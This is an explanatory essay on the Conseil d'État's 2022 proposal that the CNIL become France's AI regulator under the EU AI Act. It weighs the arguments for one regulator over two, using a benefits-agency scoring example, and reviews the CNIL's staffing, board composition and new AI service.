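# The Conseil d'État's proposal to make the CNIL France's AI regulator

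## The Conseil d'État, the CNIL and the European draft of 2021

In August 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, proposed that the country's data protection authority, the CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), also become its regulator of artificial intelligence. The European Union was then negotiating the AI Act, a regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 and that would require each member state to name a supervisory authority. The Conseil d'État made its proposal in a study, *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022), on condition that the CNIL receive far more resources, have a differently composed board and do more to help organisations comply. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. In 2025 the French government proposed a different plan, which shares supervision among many authorities.

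### The Conseil d'État

The Conseil d'État dates from 1799. One of its two jobs is to judge disputes between the public and the administration, as the highest court above 42 administrative tribunals and nine appeal courts. Someone challenging a town hall decision starts at the local tribunal, but a challenge to a measure by the government or another national body can go straight to the Conseil d'État, according to its brochure for the general public. Its rulings are binding, and its judges can annul a measure, order the administration to act and make it pay for delay. In August 2021, for example, they ordered the state to pay €10 million because air pollution in several areas still exceeded European limits.

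In its other role, as an adviser, the Conseil d'État examines every government bill before the cabinet discusses it, and delivers more than 1,000 opinions a year. Ministers usually follow these opinions but don't have to. According to the Conseil d'État's display panels for visitors, its advisory work can also include studies on any administrative question or public policy. Its representative told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it produces three or four studies a year, some on its own initiative and some on the government's order. He argued that its long experience as both judge and adviser entitled it to make proposals about how the state works.

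A study by the Conseil d'État is not binding. It decides no case and comes with no bill that a minister must defend. A Prime Minister who commissions one is free not to act on it, and publishing this one did not change the CNIL's legal powers.

The Conseil d'État had both judicial and personnel ties to the CNIL. It hears challenges to the CNIL's decisions, including challenges to guidelines and recommendations, which go directly to it. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* puts the usual wait for a ruling on such texts at about a year, unless the judges first refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice. Two seats on the CNIL's board belong to members of the Conseil d'État, and Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president since February 2019, is also a member of the Conseil. These ties don't show that the proposal was self-serving, but they mean that the Conseil d'État was recommending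 a body it knew from the inside and would continue to judge.

### The CNIL and its existing hold on AI

Parliament created the CNIL with the law of 6 January 1978 on data processing and civil liberties. It is an independent administrative authority, a state body that takes no orders from ministers. CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025) lists the 18 members of its board (*collège*): four members of parliament, two members of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, six members of the high courts, five qualified persons appointed by the cabinet and the presidents of the two houses, and the president of the commission on access to administrative documents. The board meets every week and spends much of its time on draft laws and decrees, since the government must consult it on some of them. A separate panel decides on sanctions. It consists of five board members and a chair, who may not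 be the CNIL's president. The president can send a case to that panel but has no vote on the outcome.

The CNIL's main instrument is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person, whatever technology an organisation uses to process it. It therefore applies to programs that rank benefit claimants by risk of fraud or recognise faces. The organisation behind such a program must have a precise and lawful purpose, use only the data that the purpose requires, keep them for a limited time and secure them. People can ask to see or correct their data, and can object to their use. These rules matter both when a developer trains an AI system on personal data and when somebody applies the finished system to a person. In 2022 it was still unsettled how they applied to training. The Conseil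 d'État called the GDPR's constraints on building AI systems uncertain and often exaggerated, and thought the regulation left more room than many administrations believed.

To enforce all this, the CNIL can inspect premises, demand documents, summon people to a hearing or examine a service online. It can then issue a formal notice, or fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its annual worldwide turnover. In 2025 it carried out 323 inspections and imposed 83 sanctions, with fines totalling nearly €487 million (CNIL, 2026). Those figures cover all data protection, of which AI is only a part.

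The CNIL had already published a report on the ethics of algorithms and AI in December 2017, after organising a public debate. Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* lists the report's six recommendations, which include a national platform for auditing algorithms. In the year after the Conseil d'État's study came out, the CNIL made "smart" cameras, whose software analyses the images, one of its inspection priorities, and it needed no AI law to do so.

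The GDPR gives the CNIL no authority over systems that process no personal data, though the Conseil d'État pointed out that such systems may still decide matters of great importance. Even where personal data are involved, data protection covers only part of what can go wrong. Under the draft AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (one subject to strict requirements because of its use, for example in hiring or policing) would have to manage its risks, train it on suitable data, document it, keep automatic logs, make human control possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These requirements are closer to product safety rules, such as those for lifts or pacemakers, than to rules for handling customer files, and the GDPR gave the CNIL no general mandate to check them.

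### The study and what the Prime Minister asked for

The study began with a letter, reproduced undated in an annex, from the Prime Minister to the vice-president of the Conseil d'État, who heads the institution. The Prime Minister asked for the concepts to be clarified, for a map of the AI tools public bodies were already using, and for an assessment of what AI could do for the quality of public action in fields such as health, justice, education, employment, internal security and tax. The Prime Minister also asked what conditions good use required and whether the spread of AI called for new legal safeguards. The dangers singled out in the letter were a loss of state sovereignty, breaches of privacy in the use of personal data, and decisions made with too little regard for individual circumstances.

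When commissioning the study, the Prime Minister did not ask who should regulate AI. The closest question was about legal safeguards, and it concerned AI in the administration. The Conseil d'État itself proposed giving the job to the CNIL, since it had the European draft and could see that France would soon have to choose a regulator.

Thierry Tuot, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, chaired the working group. Alexandre Lallet and Thalia Breton, also of the Conseil d'État, served as its rapporteurs. Three other members came from the Conseil d'État, and the rest were a law professor, the national coordinator for AI, and representatives of the heads of the two government services for digital affairs and public-sector reform. The CNIL had no seat, but its president, secretary general and two directors gave evidence, as did ministries, cities, hospitals, trade unions, Google, the campaign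 group AlgorithmWatch, members of the European Parliament and Commission officials.

The group also sent public bodies a questionnaire, and nearly fifty replied. More than 80% of them planned to use an AI system soon. The Conseil d'État warned against generalising from this, since the bodies that replied were probably those already interested in AI. The same caution applies wherever the study reports what "administrations" want from a regulator.

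The Prime Minister had asked for the study by the end of 2021. The general assembly of the Conseil d'État adopted it on 31 March 2022, and the institution published it on 30 August. It covers AI in the public services of the state, local government, social security bodies and other public establishments. According to its introduction, the study treats administrations "first and foremost" as designers and users of AI systems, without avoiding the question of regulation. The proposal on the CNIL accordingly takes up about four pages near the end of a main text of some 200. The press release, Conseil d'État's *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), mentions the proposal only in its last sentence.

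The rest of the study is an argument for using more AI. After surveying existing uses, from the targeting of tax audits to the matching of jobseekers with vacancies, the Conseil d'État concluded that French administrations were adopting the technology slowly, unevenly and often only as an experiment. It thought popular fears largely exaggerated and wanted a deliberately ambitious policy. But it also thought that public distrust was holding deployment back, and that the state could overcome it only by giving people reasons for trust. To that end it set out seven principles:

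- **Human primacy.** A system must serve the public interest without disproportionate harm to rights, and people must supervise it and answer for its errors.
- **Performance.** An administration should decide in advance what level of error it can accept, and automation should not make the service worse.
- **Fairness and non-discrimination.** Designers must choose openly among competing ideas of fairness and look for bias in the training data.
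- **Transparency.** People should know when an administration uses AI on them and be able to get an explanation in plain language, and the competent authorities should be able to audit the system.
- **Security.** This covers ordinary cyberattacks and also attacks peculiar to AI, such as corrupting the data from which a system learns.
- **Environmental sustainability.** Extra computing power has to be worth its ecological cost.
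- **Strategic autonomy.** France should choose and limit its dependence on others for skills, infrastructure and data.

The Conseil d'État wanted the government to turn these principles into guidelines at once. It advised against a general French law on AI because it feared the law would be too rigid and soon out of date, and because the European regulation was coming anyway. It did propose a regulator, since the European text would require one.

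### Supervision in the 2021 draft

The Conseil d'État described the supervision system in the Commission's draft as relatively complex. Under the draft, each member state designates a national supervisory authority as its lead body. This authority applies the regulation, coordinates the country's other authorities, serves as the Commission's single point of contact and represents the state on a new European Artificial Intelligence Board.

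The draft sets out two further roles, both of which the lead body would normally fill. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market and can order corrections. A notifying authority approves and monitors the notified bodies, which certify that certain high-risk systems meet the rules before they are sold. A state could give the roles to different authorities if it had organisational and administrative reasons and reported them to the Commission.

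Under the European draft, where AI is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as machinery, lifts or toys, the existing regulator for that product would remain responsible for it. The Conseil d'État counted some 70 pieces of sectoral legislation concerned.

The study uses a medical device as its example. Before selling a program that marks suspected tumours on hospital scans, a manufacturer goes to a notified body for medical devices, such as GMED, a subsidiary of the French national testing laboratory. GMED would examine the program as both a medical device and an AI system in one procedure, so that the manufacturer would not have to apply twice.

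A notifying authority must in turn designate GMED. In France, that authority is the ANSM, the national agency for the safety of medicines and health products. ANSM's *Évaluation, désignation et notification des organismes d'évaluation de la conformité en France* sets out the procedure for medical devices. A candidate submits a file, the agency's inspectors assess it with a European team, and the designation takes effect the day after the Commission publishes it in a European database. The agency continues to monitor the body's work after that.

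Market surveillance begins once hospitals are using the program. Suppose it misses tumours in one group of patients. Under the draft, the surveillance authority would have full access to the manufacturer's training and testing data and, on a reasoned request, to the source code. It could order the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall the program. If the manufacturer did nothing, the authority could ban the program from the national market and would have to tell the Commission and the other member states.

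On page 201 of the study, the Conseil d'État mistakenly assigns the surveillance of such a device to the Haute autorité de santé, which evaluates treatments and health products. A footnote in the annex correctly names the ANSM, which describes market surveillance of medical devices as its task, with the power to check a device's conformity at any time. The ANSM thus holds both roles in this sector.

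Under the Conseil d'État's plan, the CNIL would be the national supervisory authority. It would report the results of market surveillance to Brussels and represent France on the European board, but it would not test the tumour program or decide on a recall. It would also still oversee the use of the patients' data under the GDPR, because the draft left the GDPR fully in force and a system could comply with one law while breaking the other.

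Under the draft, financial supervisors would oversee AI in banks. For AI in policing, immigration and asylum, a state could choose between its data protection authority and the authorities that already supervised those services. The CNIL was therefore a candidate for part of the work even without the Conseil d'État's proposal.

Outside these fields the choice was unrestricted. It covered much of the study's subject, namely software that schools, benefit offices or employers use to make decisions about people. Nearly all the high-risk systems in the French administration belong to a category that the draft let providers check against the rules themselves, without an outside certificate, except for some biometric identification systems. No notified body would examine the system beforehand, so the first outside examination, if there was one, would come from the surveillance authority.

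The draft did not specify who would impose the fines, which could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. The Conseil d'État thought the lead authority's general remit seemed to include inspections and sanctions, but noted that the text named nobody to impose sanctions. The draft required the authority to be objective and impartial, but not independent in the way the CNIL is, so a department inside a ministry would have qualified. The version the Conseil d'État was working from in 2022 would have given France three months from the regulation's entry into force to choose its authority. Under the final Act, each state is to designate at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 153*).

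## The case for the CNIL over a new authority

France could have assigned AI regulation to a department inside a ministry, a new authority, or the CNIL. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* compares these options in about a page. It covers the ministry option in one sentence, noting that the draft would allow it. The Conseil d'État considered "a dedicated authority or service" feasible but not the best choice, for reasons that count against a new department as much as against a new authority.

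Oddly for a study of AI in public administration, the study did not raise the obvious objection to making a ministry the regulator, which is that the government would be inspecting its own software. It also did not discuss giving the job to an existing department such as the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for consumer protection and fraud control, which was already France's main market surveillance authority. Some of the study's arguments do not work against that option.

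### The arguments against a new body

The cost argument is that a new authority would need its own support services, such as human resources, accounting and IT, which the CNIL already has. The Conseil d'État did not estimate the saving, which would be limited to overheads, since an engineer who can examine training data costs much the same in either place. At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale's law committee, the CNIL's representative said that new EU digital laws, probably the AI Act most of all, strengthened its role as the central digital regulator but also greatly increased its workload. The representative worried that the CNIL could not fully meet expectations without more resources.

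The second argument is that a new authority would add another body and make the system more complex. Whoever led the supervision of AI would have to work through the market surveillance authorities that France already had. The study names eight, including the customs service for imports, the labour ministry for machinery and the civil aviation directorate for drones. The argument is fair but minor, and it favours any existing institution as much as the CNIL.

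The remaining arguments are stronger and do favour the CNIL. Many AI systems process personal data, so if France created a new authority, the organisations responsible for those systems would have to deal with both it and the CNIL. The two regulators might interpret the rules differently, and the Conseil d'État thought this more likely because it was unclear how the draft AI Act and the GDPR would apply together.

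One of the study's annexes gives an example of how two regulators could conflict. The draft AI Act provided for "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings in which developers could test new systems before putting them into service. For certain public-interest projects, developers could use personal data in a sandbox even if it had been collected for another purpose. The Conseil d'État thought the text could be read as permitting this even where the GDPR's conditions would rule it out. If a separate AI authority adopted that reading and the CNIL rejected it, one regulator would permit a public health project that the other prohibited.

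The Conseil d'État also wanted to avoid two parallel sets of proceedings against the same organisation as far as possible. It accepted that an organisation could in principle be penalised under both laws, because they have different aims, so this is an argument about good administration rather than legality. A merger would still allow both penalties, but one body could consider the total.

### The arguments for the CNIL

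The proposal rests mainly on the premise that regulating AI is very closely tied to regulating data, especially personal data. Someone has to work out how the two sets of rules apply together, and the Conseil d'État wanted a single institution to do it.

Plenty of evidence shows that AI regulation overlaps with data protection. The draft required developers of high-risk systems to look for bias and gaps in their training data, which are often records about people. Data protection law also already applies to decisions made by software. The CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* reports a penalty of nearly €825 million against Uber in a case about automated decisions.

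The Conseil d'État also pointed to the EU's own institutions, for which the draft made the European Data Protection Supervisor the AI supervisor. The Supervisor already oversees how they handle personal data, but it would be responsible for their AI systems whether or not those systems used such data. This answers the objection that a data protection authority is inherently unsuited to the work. The example is weaker as a model for France, because the EU institutions are offices, with few of the factories, networks and product markets that a national regulator must consider. The Commission also left member states free to choose a different kind of authority from the one it chose for the EU institutions.

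The last argument concerns France's representation in Brussels. National data protection authorities sit together on the European Data Protection Board, and AI supervisors would do the same on the planned AI board. The Conseil d'État saw a practical benefit in having the same authorities on both boards as far as possible, though each authority might send different people to the two. If most other countries chose a ministry or a telecoms regulator as their AI supervisor, the boards would still differ, and the CNIL could only guarantee that France took consistent positions on both.

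### The head of a network

The study proposes entrusting the CNIL with the *pilotage*, or steering, of AI regulation. The CNIL would coordinate, supervise and head a network rather than regulate all AI itself, because much of the work requires knowledge of a sector, such as railway timetables or betting, as well as of AI.

The Conseil d'État therefore suggested that existing regulators handle AI in their own fields under the CNIL's supervision. It named, among others, the regulators for telecoms, energy and transport, the competition authority, the two financial supervisors, and the regulators for online gambling and broadcasting. Professional bodies with regulatory powers could also take part. Under a delegation from the CNIL, a sector regulator might approve or help approve notified bodies. It might also propose penalties, possibly acting as prosecutor while the CNIL decided the case. The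 CNIL would then not have to hire a second set of sector experts.

The power to help approve notified bodies would matter less than it seems, since few systems in the administration would need a certificate from one. The Conseil d'État wanted the regulation to expressly allow administrations to choose outside certification even when it wasn't required. It thought this would usually cost more but would help in court and reassure the public. France had an advantage because, according to the study, its national testing laboratory was the only conformity assessment body in Europe with a team dedicated to AI.

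Short accounts of the proposal left out the network. *Council of State recommends CNIL enforce future AI regulation*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports the recommendation that the CNIL receive power to act against AI violations. It quotes the "strong adherence" between AI and data regulation but does not mention sector regulators. The IAPP was working from a summary, and the Conseil d'État's own press release also omitted the sector regulators.

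The draft did not cover all AI. The December 2021 version, which the Conseil d'État summarised, excluded military and national security systems, and systems built only for scientific research. It also excluded general-purpose systems, such as those that recognise images or answer questions, until someone used them to build a system with a specific purpose. The draft banned some systems outright. Of the remaining systems it covered, those outside the high-risk category had to meet some transparency rules at most.

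### A benefits agency under two regulators

Suppose a benefits agency builds a program that scores every claimant's file for risk and sends the highest-scoring files to its inspectors. Cnaf (2026), the national family benefits fund, describes its own risk-scoring algorithm, which helps local offices decide which files to check. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026) reports that France Travail, the public employment service, has tested a program that selects jobseekers for checks. The test covered 7,000 files, and the program could be extended to more than six million people.

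These tools can help agencies find improper payments. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* cites a Norwegian program for checking students who said they lived away from home. Of the students it selected, 11.6% were receiving support they were not entitled to, compared with 5.5% of students picked at random. But the study also notes that in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for directing fraud investigations, breached the right to private life, partly because it was so opaque. In Australia, 400,000 people received compensation after unlawful demands for repayment.

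With a separate AI authority, the agency would first have to find out which rules apply. The draft's high-risk list included the management of social benefits, from eligibility to the recovery of payments. It is debatable whether this covers a program that only chooses whom to check, so the AI authority would have to decide. If the program is high-risk, the agency, as its developer, must assess it against the draft's requirements. The agency must also assess the program's effect on data protection under the GDPR, for which it answers to the CNIL.

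The agency then has to test the program for bias. To learn whether it picks out disabled claimants too often, the agency needs to know which claimants are disabled. The draft would let it use such sensitive data to correct bias, provided it took precautions such as replacing names with codes. The AI authority might want a large test for reliable results, while the CNIL might think the same test uses too much medical information. Neither could overrule the other, so the agency couldn't satisfy both until they agreed.

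If the program goes into service and claimants complain, both authorities would investigate and ask for much the same documents. Both would also ask whether inspectors can set a score aside in practice, since the draft required effective human control and the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by machine. In November 2025 an ethics working group discussed the family benefits fund's algorithm, and the minutes describe human intervention, and how much freedom staff have, as the central question (Cnaf, 2025).

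A formal right to override the computer is little evidence that staff actually check its results. The study mentions a Polish system for sorting the unemployed into three groups, in which staff questioned fewer than 1% of the results. If two authorities saw similar evidence, one might accept more training for inspectors while the other demanded that the agency stop using the scores.

Finally, both could open penalty proceedings. Benefits bodies do face penalties under data law. For example, the law firm DWF (2026) reported in its newsletter that the CNIL had penalised France Travail for inadequate data security.

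### The same agency under one regulator

If the CNIL regulates both AI and data protection, a public agency can ask it in one request whether an AI program is high-risk and how much medical data the agency may use to test the program for bias. The Conseil d'État suggested that data protection officers, who already advise public bodies on the GDPR, could take responsibility for all of those bodies' AI systems. The agency's officer would then deal with a regulator they already know. If someone complains about the program, the CNIL conducts one investigation, makes findings under both data protection and AI law, and can weigh the penalties together.

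The agency still has to obey both laws, and the disagreement over medical data remains, but it is now between colleagues at the CNIL, whose board can settle it. The agency gets a quicker and more certain answer. The public may never learn of the disagreement, and has to trust the board to weigh both sides fairly. This is one reason the Conseil d'État wanted to change the board's membership.

Even so, the CNIL would not be the only body monitoring the agency. The Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles complaints of discrimination, examined these algorithms in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026). It criticised the reasons given for treating groups of claimants differently and the failure to evaluate the effects on the people selected.

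Algorithms can also be challenged in court. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that ten more organisations joined a case before the Conseil d'État against the family benefits fund's algorithm. The campaign group says an internal study by the fund in 2025 recognised discriminatory effects. A single regulator for AI and data would not have removed either of these other routes.

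### Systems that use no personal data

The argument is strongest for the benefits agency, because every file is about a person. But the Conseil d'État recognised that some important AI systems use no personal data. One example is a program that controls valves and pressure in a city's water network using readings from sensors in the pipes. The draft classed safety components in the water supply as high-risk.

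Most of the case for the CNIL fails here because the GDPR doesn't apply to the program. The water company would have one regulator for it under either plan, so it wouldn't face conflicting doctrines or a second penalty. The CNIL's experience with personal records is also of little use in judging whether a pressure sensor produces good training data.

Choosing the CNIL would still save on overheads and avoid creating another institution, but so would choosing the DGCCRF. The European precedent also still applies, though it shows only that a data protection body may do such work. The network would help if a sector regulator had the missing expertise. The study's examples cover energy and transport but none is specific to water, so the CNIL might have to build up that knowledge itself.

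How much this matters depends on how common such systems are, and the Conseil d'État gave no figures. Leaving aside regulated products, its table of the draft's high-risk uses lists eight areas. Seven mainly concern decisions about people, in fields such as education, employment and policing, and the eighth covers infrastructure and environmental protection. Industrial products would go to their own regulators in any case, so the central premise holds for most of the work that France was free to assign.

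The courts have also kept the category of "no personal data" narrow. Conseil d'État (2026), a digest of the court's rulings, includes a decision of 13 February 2026 on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Such data count as anonymous only if the risk of identifying someone is insignificant, so an agency can't avoid the CNIL's oversight just by deleting names from its files.

Some important systems would fall outside both laws. The study mentions AI that projects the map of schools 10, 20 or 50 years ahead. A ministry could run such a program on population totals, so the GDPR would not apply, and use the results to decide which schools to close. The draft's high-risk list didn't mention this use. The Conseil d'État thought individual data rights were inadequate in such cases because the fairness of the whole system was at issue. It wanted citizens, unions and associations to help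 design and correct public AI systems, which doesn't depend on who the regulator is.

### Coordination between two bodies

Two separate authorities could avoid some of the benefits agency's trouble by publishing joint guidance on bias tests, sharing documents, inspecting together, taking account of each other's penalties and giving the agency a single address for its questions. The Conseil d'État did not weigh this alternative when it rejected a new authority. This is a gap in its reasoning, because its own plan relies on the CNIL coordinating with eight or more sector regulators. If the CNIL can do that, it is hard to see why an AI authority could not work with the CNIL.

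The best answer is that an AI authority would have to coordinate with the CNIL over almost every system that makes decisions about people, whereas a telecoms regulator would have to do so over AI only now and then. Coordination also works only while both sides agree. The GDPR requires the CNIL to act independently, so another authority's interpretation could not bind it, and a conflict might go unresolved until a court ruled. If the CNIL held both roles, its board could settle the matter itself.

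A single regulator is therefore better for the benefits agency, though perhaps not by as much as the Conseil d'État implied, and makes almost no difference for the water company. A country that expected most of its difficult cases to come from infrastructure and industry could reasonably choose a technical regulator and have it consult the data protection authority. The Conseil d'État was mainly considering public services, where the difficult cases are about people.

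### Further tasks for the regulator

The Conseil d'État suggested two more possible tasks for the AI regulator, one of which was hosting an ethics forum. The CNIL's legal duties already include considering the ethical questions that data processing raises, and the Conseil d'État thought the AI regulator should do the same for AI. But it doubted that a body busy with daily supervision could also run a permanent public debate. It wanted the regulator to draw on France's national ethics committee, whose pilot committee on digital ethics had published opinions on chatbots, facial recognition and automated vehicles.

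A separate group within the regulator, independent of its board, would discuss these opinions and what they meant for applying the law. Its members would include experts from many disciplines, someone from the digital ethics committee, and representatives of associations, unions, operators and users. The Conseil d'État did not want an ethics committee for every AI system, partly because too few people were qualified to serve on one.

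The regulator's other, more delicate task could be to approve administrations' demands for private companies' data. The Conseil d'État wanted administrations to be able, in some cases, to compel companies to share data for building public AI systems. It compared this with the compulsory purchase of land, except that the company would keep its data. An administration would have to show that it needed the data, which it would not if other available data gave good enough results. The expected benefits would also have to outweigh the harm to trade secrets and to the people described in the data. A court or an independent authority might have to approve each demand, and the study says this authority could be the AI regulator.

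If the CNIL became the AI regulator, it might have to approve the forced transfer of personal data to a government department and later inspect the system the department had trained on that data. The CNIL knows how to judge the harm to privacy, but it would be inspecting a system it had helped make possible. The study does not discuss that conflict.

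## The reforms demanded of the CNIL and its AI service of 2023

The Conseil d'État made its choice of the CNIL as AI regulator conditional on a "profound transformation" of the institution as it stood in 2022. The CNIL would need far more staff and money, and a different view of its role. It was to support innovation as well as protect people from a threat, and to persuade the public that it did both. The Conseil d'État also wanted a different board, the means to hire senior staff, and more effort on advice, and it raised the possibility of a new name. It did not estimate the cost, but it warned that the change would be hard and would need political backing at the highest level.

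### Staff and money

The draft AI Act required states to give their regulator adequate resources. The Conseil d'État called for "massive" investment at once, because it thought the public would accept AI in public services only if the regulator could credibly check those systems. It rated the CNIL among Europe's leading data protection authorities but also among the smallest, even for the country's size. The CNIL received only 25 extra posts in 2022. Britain doubled its regulator's staff when the GDPR arrived, although it knew it was leaving the EU. That comparison is a little unfair to France, since Britain kept the GDPR's rules in its own law and needed the staff anyway.

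The CNIL grew from 200 full-time posts when its president, Marie-Laure Denis, arrived in 2019 to 288 at the start of 2024, according to *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination* (Denis, 2024), her written answers to MPs before her reappointment. That is a 44% increase, but annual complaints rose by about the same proportion between 2018 and 2023, so most of the new staff were probably handling the extra work created by the GDPR.

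After that, growth nearly stopped. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists a staff of 303 and a budget of €30.2 million. Complaints reached 20,150 in 2025, a quarter more than two years earlier. The budget was flat between 2024 and 2025, Denis told the law committee in December 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 24*, 2025). Meanwhile, EU laws on online platforms, data sharing and political advertising had given the CNIL new work, and work under the AI Act was still to come.

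Denis also wrote in the annual report that part of the extra work comes from having to consult other regulators more. This matters for the network of sector regulators that the Conseil d'État wanted the CNIL to lead. The network may well save money, as the Conseil d'État expected, but the study did not count the cost of running it.

In April 2026 an MP asked Denis what Parliament could do to help the CNIL. She replied, half joking, that it needed money. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026), the CNIL had a quarter to a third as many staff as its British and German counterparts for roughly the same remit. She added that at least ten parliamentary reports had supported more resources, and that complaints in the first three months of 2026 were 75% higher than a year before. The CNIL imposed fines worth about sixteen times its budget in 2025, but the money from fines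 goes to the Treasury.

The CNIL has grown since 2022, but the change of scale has not happened. The gap with Britain that the Conseil d'État complained about was still there four years later.

Pay is harder to judge. The Conseil d'État thought the CNIL needed a mix of junior and senior people, and of career civil servants and contract staff, to keep its interpretation of the law up to date. It found that the CNIL's salaries made senior people hard to recruit. CNIL (2026), a one-page set of key figures, reports that 84% of staff are in category A, the top tier of the French civil service, with an average age of 40. But category A includes both recent graduates and heads of department, so the figure is a poor measure of seniority. Denis has pointed to a wider range of professions, including three economists and an innovation laboratory with sociologists and designers. That is welcome, but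 it doesn't make up for a shortage of experienced people.

### More advice, or more fines?

The Conseil d'État insisted that most of any new money should go to advice and help with compliance rather than to authorisations, inspections and sanctions. Many administrations had told it that the CNIL stepped in too late and sometimes too rigidly, so that projects were delayed or abandoned. They wanted a knowledgeable contact early on and guidelines explaining how the CNIL interpreted the rules. The CNIL inspects these same administrations, however, and some of what they called rigidity may have been what the law required.

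The CNIL gives a lot of advice, but it has not turned away from punishment. In 2025 it handled 1,351 requests from professionals and issued 90 opinions on draft laws and decrees, compared with 323 inspections, according to its *Annual report* (2026). Its sanctions rose from 11 in 2018 to 42 in 2023 and 83 in 2025, helped by a simplified procedure for minor cases that Parliament created in 2022. These counts don't show how the CNIL divides its money, since one inspection can take far longer than answering a letter.

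The CNIL's most intensive form of advice is what it calls a sandbox, in which a team of its lawyers and engineers works with an organisation for about six months on the data protection side of a new project, then writes up its recommendations. Unlike the sandboxes in the draft AI Act, it can't relax any legal requirement. One round was devoted to AI in public services, the subject of the Conseil d'État's study, and the CNIL chose four projects and gave some help to four more (CNIL). Between 25 and 60 organisations apply for each round, but only 12 received full support between 2021 and January 2024. Participants told the CNIL they were satisfied, and it publishes the lessons from each round for others to use. The programme is still tiny compared with the number of administrations that plan to use AI.

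The CNIL's image has changed less than the Conseil d'État hoped. At the hearing in April 2026, Denis was still telling MPs that the CNIL was not only a data protection policeman, and conceded that it perhaps didn't publicise its advisory work enough. She pointed out to the committee that she had brought her director of legal support and nobody from the inspections department. For 2026, however, the CNIL has set aside half of its inspections and enforcement for data security after a run of large leaks, which leaves the other half for AI and everything else.

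### Who sits on the board

The Conseil d'État wanted to overhaul the board's structure, bringing in AI specialists and giving more seats to people involved in innovation. The existing structure leaves little room for either, since only five of the 18 seats are for qualified persons. Even if the government and the presidents of the two houses filled all five with engineers and entrepreneurs, those members would have fewer than a third of the votes.

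A real change in the CNIL's membership would therefore require Parliament to amend the law. The Conseil d'État, which holds two of the 18 seats, did not say how many seats innovators should have or whose seats they should take.

Parliament had not made the change by 2025, when the CNIL still listed the same seats. Denis said in her 2024 answers that the existing members already had several kinds of expertise. She wanted the qualified persons to include people who know computing, and people who can represent citizens and the organisations that use data, especially private companies. Those who make the appointments could choose such people under the present law. This would improve the board's knowledge without changing its balance much.

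### Innovation and protection in one institution

The Conseil d'État wanted to change the board because of how it thought conflicts should be settled. It accepted that innovation, efficient administration and competitiveness are unavoidably in tension with people's rights, and that somebody has to decide between them under any institutional arrangement. It preferred that people of very different outlooks debate these conflicts within one board, which would then make a single decision.

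The Conseil d'État denied that the reforms would make data protection secondary. The CNIL's reputation in Europe rests on its data protection work, and the Conseil d'État wanted it to build on that experience. The GDPR would also still apply in full, which would limit what the board could legally concede.

An obvious objection to a mixed board is that a fundamental right is not just one interest to weigh against others. A regulator whose only job is protection can refuse in public, and the government then has to respond. On a mixed board, the members who favour protection may concede a point before anyone outside hears about it. The GDPR is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because much of it depends on judgement, such as whether a project needs a given piece of data. New members could also affect sanctions, because everyone on the CNIL's sanctions panel comes from the board.

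Anyone who thinks the CNIL has become too lenient can go to court, but people affected by its leniency are less likely to do so than the companies it penalises. A company that the CNIL fines knows about the fine and has lawyers. Someone affected by lenient guidance on training data may never learn that the guidance exists, and has to rely on a campaign group to bring the case.

A second worry is that the same regulator may advise on a project and later inspect it. For the 2024 Paris Olympics, for example, France allowed an experiment with cameras whose software looked for events such as crowd surges, abandoned objects or people entering forbidden areas. The CNIL helped the software's suppliers at Parliament's request. It also carried out about ten inspections during the Games, some of them on these cameras, and more afterwards. Denis told the Assemblée nationale that the CNIL had found no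 breaches.

That result could mean that the advice worked, or that the CNIL was reluctant to find fault with systems it had helped to shape. The Olympic case is more reassuring because an independent committee, with two members chosen by the CNIL, evaluated the experiment separately. Complying with data protection law doesn't make a system useful, though, and the technology performed unevenly. Denis said that between half and 70% of alerts for weapons or people falling over were false, though the software was better at detecting vehicles driving the wrong way.

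MPs at the same hearing raised conflicting concerns about the CNIL. Sophie Ricourt Vaginay asked how it would protect rights without holding back innovation and police work. Éric Pauget complained that the state was paying for towns to install number-plate readers that the CNIL would not let municipal police use. Jean-François Coulomme thought the CNIL couldn't inspect everything and wanted organisations to collect far less data.

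Denis denied that regulation had caused Europe to fall behind in AI. She said that most of the AI Act did not yet apply and that Europe had only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 50% for the United States. She also argued that many French people distrust AI and that suitable regulation would make them readier to accept it. The Conseil d'État makes a similar case for regulation. The venture capital figures show that Europe has other problems, but regulation may still hold it back, and the claim about trust is plausible but unproven.

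The Dutch data protection authority offers a compromise, which Denis called particularly interesting in 2024. It has a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms and is structurally separate from GDPR enforcement. The two teams share a building and management but don't have to agree on every judgement. France could copy this arrangement to protect the GDPR staff from pressure to be helpful. However, it would lose some of what the Conseil d'État wanted, since the merger was meant to have the same people settle both questions.

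The merger need not weaken protection, but it easily could if innovators held a majority on the board and the board did not disclose its reasons. Adding a few AI specialists to the existing members would be much less risky. The Conseil d'État did not specify how many of the members would be innovators or AI specialists, so its assurance that protection would not be given lower priority is hard to test.

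### The AI service

In January 2023, less than five months after the study came out, the CNIL announced an artificial intelligence service staffed by five lawyers and specialised engineers. The English version of the announcement, CNIL (2023), is dated 26 January. The service belongs to the technology and innovation directorate, then led by Bertrand Pailhès, who had earlier coordinated France's national AI strategy.

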